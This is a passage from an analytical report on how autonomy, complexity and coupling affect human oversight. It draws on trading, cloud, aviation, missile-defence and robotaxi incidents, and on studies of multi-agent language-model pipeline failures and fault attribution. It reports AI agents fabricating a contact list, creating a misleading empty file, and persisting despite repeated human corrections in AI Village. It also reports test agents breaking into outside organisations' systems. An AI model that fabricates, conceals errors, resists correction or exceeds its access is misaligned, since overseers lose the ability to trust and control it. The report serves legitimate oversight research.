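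According to the joint findings, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

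The exchange's software ended the fall in the futures price by halting trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to come back, and prices steadied and then recovered. Nobody had to understand the whole market for this to work.

This was a highly complex and tightly coupled system, with a feedback loop between programs owned by different companies. It was also highly autonomous, though the selling program had only one simple rule. An approval step might have helped. This sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same fund, made partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, took more than five hours.

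*The Flash Crash*, a research presentation based on the futures exchange's audit trail, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. The trading records show that they behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three previous trading days. The presentation attributes the price fall to a large, brief imbalance between investors who wanted to sell and those who wanted to buy. It also quotes a survey in which over 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers considered "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" a main cause of that day's turbulence.

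The traders' autonomy was just as high on the quiet days, which is evidence that autonomy alone was not enough to cause a crash. But the market was presumably about as complex on those days too, so the comparison doesn't show which property matters more. Both autonomy and complexity may make a system fragile without determining when it fails.

### Two programs at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to much of the internet. On the night of 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service became unreachable in its Northern Virginia region, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces the disruption to the automation that maintains the service's entries in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.

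A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive requests. Copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in three locations and put the plans into effect. That night two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
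3. The slow Enactor reached the database's main entry and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The fast Enactor finished with a routine clean-up of very old plans, and deleted the one that had just come into force.

The main entry now contained no addresses, and the automation could not repair it. Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes and had restored the entries by 2:25 a.m.

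The system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on the database to keep a "lease" on each server, and by then many leases had expired. When the database came back online, the system tried to renew so many at once that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

That recovery created a backlog in the network, so new servers started up without working connections. Automatic health checks then marked healthy equipment as failed, and a failover mechanism took it out of service. Engineers switched the mechanism off at 9:36. Customers had also been unable to file support cases for almost three hours during the night. AWS had designed its support site to bypass the account system if it did not respond, but this time the system returned incorrect responses.

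The automation rates high on autonomy, complexity and coupling, and again had almost no discretion. Observation worked fairly well and the engineers had plenty of control, but they did not know how the recovery would unfold and had too little time to intervene before each fault spread.

Of the four cases, this one is the clearest argument against relying on approvals. A reviewer would have approved the slow Enactor's plan, because it was correct when the work began. The newer plan was also correct, and deleting old plans is sensible. The error was in the timing of these steps, which a reviewer could not have seen from any single request. AWS ran several Enactors to make the service more resilient, so the case also fits Sagan's warning that backups can add dangers of their own.

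AWS used both kinds of remedy. It disabled the Planner and Enactor automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, which reduced autonomy. It also said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, which loosens coupling.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a blog post by a reliability specialist, predicts a harder version of this problem. If companies let AI agents respond to outages first, people will have to handle only the faults that the agents could not repair, along with any changes the agents made while trying. Knight's engineers also made an outage worse while trying to fix it, but they knew what they had just changed.

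### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to counter this. If a sensor on the fuselage showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

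On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was badly calibrated and gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS started again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, a false sensor reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

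Oversight failed first for lack of knowledge, because the pilots' manuals had not described MCAS. The system was also harder to observe because the faulty sensor reading that triggered it also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. In Perrow's terms, the sensor was a common-mode connection. Coupling was tight because a crew had seconds to react while flying near the ground.

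MCAS was a small function with one rule and no discretion, but it could move a critical control repeatedly without the pilots' consent. Of the four cases, it best supports the autonomy view. If MCAS had needed consent before each movement, the pilots would probably have refused after the first few. Boeing's later redesign limits MCAS to one activation each time the sensors detect a high angle, and prevents it from overpowering the pilot's control column. The software also compares both sensors, which adds a connection, but a useful one, because MCAS now doesn't act when they disagree.

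The organisation and its people mattered as well. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew using the same manual met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. Lion Air sent the aircraft out again the next morning without fixing the faulty sensor.

### A known fault at Dhahran

In all four cases the systems were at least moderately complex, and the way their parts interacted surprised people. The failure of a Patriot missile battery in the 1991 Gulf War is harder to describe that way. On 25 February the battery, at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans.

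GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, found an arithmetic error in the missile battery's computer. After the radar detected a missile, the computer calculated which part of the sky the radar should search next. It stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted this for the calculation. The error grew in proportion to the time since the last restart.

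| Hours since restart | Error in the clock (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the radar would look in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

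The Army already had the data to work out when the system would stop working, but did not do so. On 11 February the project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a clear shift after eight hours, and engineers released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

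Autonomy has little to do with this failure. A Patriot battery could operate manually or automatically, but an operator cannot approve an attack on a missile that the system has failed to track. Complexity and coupling also explain little, because a single error grew steadily and predictably and took most of a day to become dangerous. The crew did not know what people in Alabama knew about the fault.

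*Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, concludes that this was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. It also argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure, which it attributes to the distance between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it. The designers had expected the system to be mobile and run for only a few hours in one place, but the soldiers used it to guard fixed sites around the clock.

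The point about distance is convincing, but the point about culture is overstated. The 21 February warning could have included an instruction for crews to restart every eight hours, which would have required no new software. An organisation with the habits the Berkeley group described would probably have asked how long its batteries were actually running.

Fear of interactions even made matters worse. US commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they thought the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Israelis did use recorders and found the shift. Perrow's theory encourages worries like the US commanders', but here the worry kept them from collecting data that could have exposed a simple fault.

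### Cars with a driver and cars without

Road driving comes closer to a comparison of autonomy levels, because Level 2 cars, which a driver must watch continuously, do much the same task as driverless Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's robotaxis. If autonomy makes oversight difficult, the Level 4 cars should cause more trouble.

US crash data cannot settle this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving both driverless cars and Level 2 systems, but its June 2025 rules set different thresholds. A driverless car's operator had to report even minor damage, while the maker of a Level 2 system had to report only more serious crashes, such as those that set off an airbag or sent someone to hospital. The reports also leave out the total distance driven, so they can't be used to calculate crash rates.

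Waymo's own researchers reported in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, the company's driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have in the same cities. No equally careful figure is available for Level 2 systems, and makers have an incentive to publish flattering ones. A low crash rate also shows that a car drives well, but not that people can oversee it.

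NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, comes closer to measuring oversight. The agency closed it in April 2024 after examining hundreds of crashes. It had enough data to judge what the driver could have seen in 109 of them, and in 59 of those an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact. These drivers had a clear view, a steering wheel and a brake pedal, so they could observe and control the car, but they seem to have stopped paying attention.

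That result counts against the view that oversight is easy whenever a person stays in charge. It also gives little support to the complexity view, since a car approaching a stationary lorry is a simple situation. The best explanation is probably the human-factors one, that people supervise badly when they rarely have to intervene.

### When the robotaxis asked for help

A Level 4 system had a different problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and cars stood waiting in the road.

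Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 per cent of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

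*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo car helped delay an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most reports from the public and city staff came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already stuck in the road.

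The robotaxis shared remote support, and waits for a shared resource can grow suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that a team can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 25, the backlog grows by five a minute and reaches 300 cars after an hour. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a company may have to release cars in a particular order. He suspects that systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would.

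According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also delayed answers to people outside the company who called the emergency hotline. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

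Asking for confirmation made the cars less autonomous. This was cautious and probably improved safety on an ordinary day. But it also made hundreds of otherwise separate cars depend on one group of people, which tightened the coupling of the whole fleet. Level 2 cars would not have had this problem because each has its own driver.

Waymo responded by making its cars more independent. It can now notify them that a region has lost power, and its director of product management said that at dark signals "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company has also added an alert for sudden surges in requests, which should help staff act sooner. However, if a more independent car misjudges a dark junction, it may no longer send a request that would have given someone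 the chance to notice.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake might also take out the phone network. Smith points out that the cars could then receive no remote help, however many people were ready to give it.

The case also shows how uncertain an autonomy rating can be. Smith argues that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it stops in a live traffic lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. Waymo describes its cars as fully autonomous, but they rate medium on the three-point scale used here because a person approves some of their actions.

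### What incident records leave out

Incident reports describe the days when something went wrong. Knight's router handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares, and the Amazon automation normally updated its plans without trouble, but neither official account gives the number of uneventful days. The accounts show that some complex systems have failed, but without that number nobody can say whether complex systems fail more often than simple ones. Waymo's figure of 7,000 signals crossed by its cars is a rare exception, although the company did not say how many crossings involved a request for help.

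Different reporting requirements can make the same event look large or small. Waymo recorded 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut, but the city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. City staff say they undercounted because they were busy with the emergency. The SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand, and wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo had 829 cars in the area, so the 1,500 figure must refer to stops, not cars.

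Companies also choose much of what the public learns. Waymo published its number of stops voluntarily and reserved the right to keep such figures confidential in future. At the March hearing it declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car, the number an assessor would most like to know. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers, so it would probably never publicly report a similar conflict between two programs if an engineer spotted it within a minute.

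Smaller failures often become known only because a larger one followed. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a disaster drill. The SEC describes this loss in its order about Knight's larger 2012 loss, and criticises the firm for fixing only the specific fault that had occurred. In June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, which the city reported in a footnote to its filing about the December incident.

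Hindsight also affects the ratings. The SEC writes that a simple double-check could have averted Knight's loss. This is very likely true, but readers of the order already know which of the firm's many servers and procedures mattered. They also pay more attention to the reused flag, so the router looks more complex to them than it would have in July 2012. The remedy is to give raters only the design documents, mix in similar systems that never failed, and have at least two people rate each system.

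### The incidents side by side

The ratings below do not meet that standard, because they are based on accounts written after the incidents. In each of the first four incidents, software acted without approval inside a system that was at least moderately complex and tightly coupled, so the ratings alone cannot distinguish between the two views.

None of the four programs had any real discretion, so a rater who counts only discretion as autonomy would rate them all low and treat them as four strong cases for the complexity view, while a rater who considers only whether a person approved each action would rate them all high. The last column avoids this dispute by recording what an approval would have achieved, which differs even among programs with the same rating.

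| Incident | Autonomy | Complexity | Coupling | Conditions that failed | Would approving each action have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market crash, 2010 | High | High | Tight | Knowledge, observation, intervention | Possibly, if a trader had watched the price |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | High | Moderate | Tight | All four | No, there were far too many orders |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | High, for one narrow function | Moderate | Tight | Knowledge, observation, intervention | Probably |
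| AWS, 2025 | High | High | Tight | Knowledge, intervention | Probably not, since each action looked correct |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Varied with operating mode | Low, for this fault | Loose, for this fault | Knowledge, observation | No |
| Level 2 cars in the Autopilot investigation | Medium | Low | Tight | Observation, intervention | Impractical while driving |
| Waymo in the power cut, 2025 | Medium | Moderate for the fleet | Tight, through remote support | Observation, intervention | No, waiting for approval caused part of the delay |

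## What experiments show about pipelines of AI components

Researchers can run an agent pipeline hundreds of times on the same tasks, changing the connections between its models while keeping the models fixed. Nobody could do that with Knight's router or the stock market of 2010. But most of these experiments measure whether the pipeline completes its task, and only a few measure how easily people can work out what went wrong.

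### How a pipeline works

An agent works in a loop. A language model plans a step and acts, usually by calling a tool such as a search engine or a code editor. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, and then the model plans its next step. A pipeline joins several agents, each with a role that the developer sets mainly through written instructions.

Many pipelines also have an orchestrator, a component that divides the task and decides which agent acts next. Magentic-One, the five-agent system that needed 90 messages to compare presidential birthplaces, has an orchestrator that directs a fixed team and makes a new plan when, for example, a web search stalls. Captain-Agent, another research system, assembles a different team for each task.

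Agents hand over work in messages or leave it in a shared memory, such as a folder they can all read. The form of a message can matter a great deal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in one sentence, which is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form, the booking agent would have found two empty fields and asked about them.

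One could blame the booking agent for guessing, or the free-text message for being vague enough to allow a guess. The same ambiguity about where the fault lies recurs in studies of real pipeline failures.

### Fourteen types of failure

In the best-known study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks: AG2, ChatDev, MetaGPT, AppWorld, HyperAgent, Magentic-One and OpenManus. A run counted as a failure if the system did not accomplish its task. They read 150 runs closely and identified 14 types of failure in three groups.

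To test the list, three annotators independently labelled 15 runs. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled runs in bulk, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent ignores a requirement, repeats a finished step or does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent withholds information, drifts off the task or acts against its own stated reasoning |
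| Checking the result | 24% | The run ends too early, or the check is missing or wrong |

The top and middle rows can each include both failures that come from connections and failures within a single agent, so the middle row does not measure the share due to connections alone. The most common type in that row is an agent whose actions don't match its reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. In the top row, an agent may repeat a finished step because its model failed to track its progress or because the orchestrator assigned the step twice.

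Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, re-examined the runs labelled as misalignment between agents for clear cases in which one agent misjudged what another knew, intended or was supposed to do. They excluded 258 runs from AG2 because in those an assistant worked with a program that only executed code, so there was no second agent to misjudge. Among 242 other runs, they found 39 clear cases. They counted a case only if the record also showed what the agent should have done instead, so they will have missed some real misunderstandings. Even so, the figure of 32 per cent probably overstates how often agents misunderstand one another.

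In the recount, results also depended heavily on the model. When MetaGPT ran on GPT-4o, 28 of the 53 runs examined were clear cases of one agent misjudging another, compared with 4 of 47 when it ran on a Claude model.

There is reason to be cautious about the percentages, because the models in Cemri and colleagues' dataset (versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama) are much weaker than those available in late 2026. The categories have lasted better. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (July 2026) found that the 14 types were still a strong baseline in its experiments, although it argues that the best list for any system has to come from that system's own runs.

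### What changed when the design changed

Cemri and colleagues also altered two of the frameworks while keeping the same models. One was ChatDev, which imitates a software company, with agents as chief executive, programmer, tester and so on. Running on GPT-4o, it originally completed 25 per cent of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34 per cent. In a separate version, work went back through the agents until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it had passed every review, and the success rate reached 41 per cent.

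AG2 improved less on mathematics problems. Clearer instructions raised its accuracy with GPT-4 from about 85 to 90 per cent, and a new arrangement of agents made little difference. So better design prevents some failures without a change of model, but ChatDev still failed most of its tasks after the redesign.

A feedback loop made ChatDev more reliable, which is in slight tension with the complexity view because Perrow counts such loops among the signs of a complex system. Ishfaq and Melo cite another study with a similar result, in which closed-loop designs neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that made linear pipelines collapse. A loop that sends work back for correction may well be worth having, but it also makes the record of a run longer and harder to follow, so a pipeline could become more reliable and harder to oversee at the same time. Both results concern how well the system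 performed, so they don't show whether this happens.

### Changing only the handovers

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the connections between components. Three agents worked in sequence on each of 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

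Each combination ran in two versions. In the simple one, an agent received the question and the previous agent's answer. In the structured one, the pipeline validated each answer, passed it on in a fixed format and kept a record, and the critic saw both earlier answers. The models and the order of roles stayed the same, and no person approved anything in either version, so autonomy was constant. These are some of the results:

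| Planner, executor, critic | Type of question | Correct, simple version | Correct, structured version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Claude, Claude | Programming | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | Programming | 71.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | Programming | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | Standardised exams | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | Logic | 71.5% | 71.4% |

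Gemini alone answered 99.2 per cent of the programming questions correctly. With GPT-4o as its critic in the simple pipeline, accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent, close to the 69.3 per cent that GPT-4o scored alone, so the critic must have replaced many right answers with wrong ones. The structured handover prevented almost all of this loss.

On the logic questions, by contrast, no combination gained even four percentage points. Across all 24 comparisons, accuracy rose in 17, stayed the same in two and fell slightly in five. The individual components mattered at least as much as the connections between them, since Gemini alone did about as well as the best pipeline on every type of question.

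Barrak changed the format, the record and the critic's information together, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Barrak also kept the number of agents at three. A fuller test of the complexity view would add agents or links one at a time while giving each agent the same freedom. It would measure how many faults people caught as well as how many answers were right.

Other research suggests that the layout of a pipeline affects which kinds of failure occur as well as how many. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to agree on probabilities. In one case, agents working in sequence gave a confident figure without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In another, agents that criticised one another's work abandoned a correct minority view. According to the paper, it is feasible to predict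 a system's likely failures from its specification. If this holds for more than a handful of cases, an assessor could use such predictions to prepare overseers before a pipeline goes into service.

### Faults where components meet

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source agent projects and analysed a sample of 385 faults. The two most common causes were mismatched data formats (28.0 per cent) and changes in software the projects relied on (21.9 per cent). In a typical mismatch, a model produces output that is nearly in the required format, and a conventional program that needs the exact format rejects or misreads it.

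Half of the faults therefore arose at connections between components. This fits Perrow's emphasis on connections, but most of these join a model to ordinary software, and a single agent with a few tools also has such connections. In addition, about three fifths of the sample came from frameworks for building agents rather than from finished applications. Shah and colleagues showed their list of faults to 145 practitioners, and 84 per cent said it covered what they had encountered, though some wanted more on coordination between agents and on how well people can observe the system.

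### Finding the fault

Failure attribution, which means finding the component and step that caused a failure, is the closest available measure of how hard a pipeline is to oversee. It tests two of the conditions of oversight, knowledge and observation. It is easier than real oversight in that the investigator already knows that the run failed and has no deadline.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a benchmark for this task called TraceElephant. It contains 220 failed runs: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent for software engineering. Each run comes with a full record, including everything each component received before it acted, and a working copy of the system that investigators can rerun from any point.

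Experts marked the decisive step in each run, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it two steps later, the decisive step is the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then.

Chen and colleagues tested several automatic methods for finding these steps. The most accurate method that used only a record was an AI agent that looked up parts of the record as needed. The table shows this agent's results with different amounts of information. The last row shows the results of a similar agent that could also rerun the system.

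| Information available | Found the right component | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Each component's output only | 54% | 17% |
| Output and a description of the system | 56% | 19% |
| Output and input | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

With full rather than partial records, the investigator correctly identified 30 per cent of steps instead of 17 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 76 per cent improvement, which is a relative figure. Even with full records, the investigator picked the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time. In these tests, it also knew the correct answer to the task, which overseers usually don't. Without the answer, it correctly identified 59 per cent of components and 26 per cent of steps.

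Records of inputs matter because an output may be a reasonable response to bad information. Who&When, an older benchmark, recorded only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of a failure in at least 21 per cent of its cases.

In Magentic-One runs, the investigator found the decisive step 52 per cent of the time when it came in the last third of the run, but only 8 per cent of the time when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mistake in the orchestrator's plan may have no visible effect until much later, when another agent fails. Across the three systems, orchestrators and planners caused between 18 and 29 per cent of failures. Components that act on the outside world, such as by browsing the web or editing code, caused roughly half.

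This agrees with the complexity view, since the trouble appears far from its origin, but the comparison among the three systems does not. Using full records, the investigator found the right step in 31 per cent of failures in each of the two multi-agent systems and in 30 per cent of those in SWE-Agent, the single agent. Reid and colleagues note that identifying the responsible agent is trivial when there is only one, but an engineer repairing the system needs to know which step went wrong, and that was about as hard to find in the single agent as in the multi-agent systems. The systems did different kinds of work, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason not to assume that fewer agents make oversight easier.

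*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (October 2026) points out that methods for diagnosing failures rely mainly on the record of a run and do not explicitly use a map of how the agents are connected. Perrow's theory implies that such a map should help. If investigators did no better with one, that would be evidence against the idea that connections make faults hard to find.

### How people do at the same task

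These accuracy figures are for AI investigators. Stronger models found more of the faults than small ones did, so the models of late 2026 would presumably find more still. Human investigators might do better or worse than the AI ones.

Before the experts who prepared the benchmark discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the decisive step, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had full records and were not supervising a live system. Cemri and colleagues' annotators reached 0.88 when they labelled the type of failure. The two studies used different runs and statistics, but the figures suggest that people find it easier to recognise the type of failure than to identify where it began.

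Reid and colleagues recommend two tests that would measure human oversight more directly. An organisation can plant known errors among the items its reviewers approve and count how many they catch. It can also ask reviewers to reconstruct a finished run, and record how accurate they are and how long they take. The debate has lacked a measurement of how the number of connections in a pipeline affects oversight. Researchers could get one by giving both tests to similar groups of people, using pipelines that differ only in that number.

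### Safe agents and unsafe systems

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their August 2026 report for the Australian government. It builds on their warning in the institute's 2025 report that safe agents may not make a safe system. They argue that some failures arise only when agents interact, often over many rounds, as they adapt to one another's output. Developers normally test one agent at a time, so a set of agents can pass every individual test and still fail together. Developers therefore have to test the assembled system. Gradient Institute's *New report on risks and controls for AI agents* compares testing a system to judging a team, which nobody can do by interviewing its members separately.

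An agent added to a pipeline to catch another's errors may miss them because the two share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Agents also tend to go along with what looks like a majority.

Their most vivid example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a convincing name and did not point out that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, and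 each agent spent more than eight hours on it before a person stopped the search.

The people could see everything and understood the problem, but their corrections had no effect because the list kept coming back from the agents' memories and the shared folder. This only wasted time, but the same pattern in a company's customer records would be more serious.

The argument is sound because it claims only that safe parts need not make a safe whole, which the Mars Polar Lander had already shown for conventional software. Reid and colleagues do not show how often safe agents make an unsafe system. They acknowledge that testing whole systems is difficult, because the number of possible states grows very fast with the number of agents, the same starting point can lead to different results, and simplified simulations may differ widely from real use.

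### A language model is not a simple part

AI Village is a weaker example than it appears because o3 was unreliable. It made up a contact list, and the operators later banned it for repeatedly spreading false information. Reid and colleagues say that a single agent's error sets off this kind of cascade, and that many of the failures they discuss spread or amplify such errors. They also report Barrak's finding that a flawed plan in the first step was the best single predictor of a failed run, and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

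Perrow's theory is about valves, pumps and gauges, which are simple enough for an engineer to describe completely. A language model, by contrast, may fabricate an answer, lose track of a long task or respond differently when someone rewords a request. Even a lone agent has trouble combining things it can do separately. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a test in which GPT-4 had to plan trips that met many requirements at once. GPT-4 often met individual requirements, but only 0.6 per cent of its plans met them all. Later systems, which combined stronger models with formal checking programs, reached about 65 per cent.

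This evidence suggests that some failures that seem to come from interactions between agents actually come from individual agents, and that better models will prevent some of them. The objection still doesn't support the autonomy view, because GPT-4 would have planned the trips equally badly if a person had approved every step. It suggests that reliability is a separate variable, and that an assessor should treat a single agent with many tools as a system in its own right. The results for SWE-Agent also support these conclusions.

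### A failed task is not a loss of control

Nearly all the failures in these studies were wrong answers or broken programs in a test, and none involved anyone losing control of a system. A pipeline that fails half its tasks may be useless, but it is easy to oversee if each failure produces an obvious error message, whereas a pipeline that fails one task in a thousand could be very hard to oversee if it reports success every time.

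Success rates are therefore a poor guide to oversight, and some of Cemri and colleagues' failure types matter more for it than others. An agent that repeats the same step is likely to be noticed, but a wrong or missing check can let a bad result pass as a good one. Checking failures, the smallest of the three groups, may therefore be the most important to an overseer. Attribution is a better guide than success rates, but it starts from runs already known to have failed.

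Finding the cause isn't always necessary for control either, as the five-second trading halt in 2010 showed. An investigator may also be unable to name a cause because there isn't a single one. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the record is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to identify from cases where harm emerges from many actions that were each reasonable. A benchmark that requires answers to name one component and one step cannot represent the last kind, which most resembles the conflict between Amazon's two programs.

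### When splitting the work helps

As with the older translation programs, splitting a task into stages can make it easier to oversee. Finding the fault in Barrak's pipeline took almost no investigation, because each of the three agents gave a complete answer as a letter, which a short program could compare with the correct one. If the planner was right and the executor wrong, the fault was the executor's. A single model that produced only the final letter would have left no intermediate answers to check.

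This worked because every stage produced something that could be checked on its own. An orchestrator's plan is harder to check because it may look sensible and turn out to be wrong twenty steps later, which is presumably why early faults in Magentic-One were so hard to find. The comparison also needed the correct answers, which a company would not have for the tasks it needs the pipeline to do.

Businesses seem to have chosen the more manageable designs so far. Reid and colleagues, who spoke with companies in mid-2026, report that few deliberately connect agents across business functions. When companies do use several components, for instance to answer customers' questions, one agent typically passes the full original request to a specialist. Often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. These agents also have less autonomy than others, which may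 explain their good behaviour as much as the simple layout does.

Overseers can also learn how a particular pipeline tends to fail. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system often fall into a few recurring types. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories and 26 specific types. A random sample of 50 runs contained all the broad categories and about 81 per cent of the specific types. A sample of 500 contained 95 per cent of the specific types, and only the full set contained them all.

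That is better news for overseers than Perrow's theory would lead them to expect, because a few days of reading failed runs could prepare them for most of what they will see. But knowing the types of failure doesn't let them predict specific ones. Someone who knows that agents sometimes share too little information, one of the rarest types of failure in that study, still doesn't know which fact will go missing or what it will affect. A new model or an extra agent may also make part of this experience obsolete.

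## What AI agent incidents of 2026 show about autonomy

The agents in the pipeline experiments produced wrong answers and broken programs but harmed nobody outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Hundreds of agents acted together at OpenAI, while each of Anthropic's acted alone. Both companies were measuring how well their models could attack software, and had left out some of the safeguards in customers' versions so that the tests would show the models' full ability. Nobody approved the agents' actions one by one in either case, so the incidents allow a rough comparison of systems with similar autonomy but very different amounts of interaction between agents.

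### How separate agents became a group

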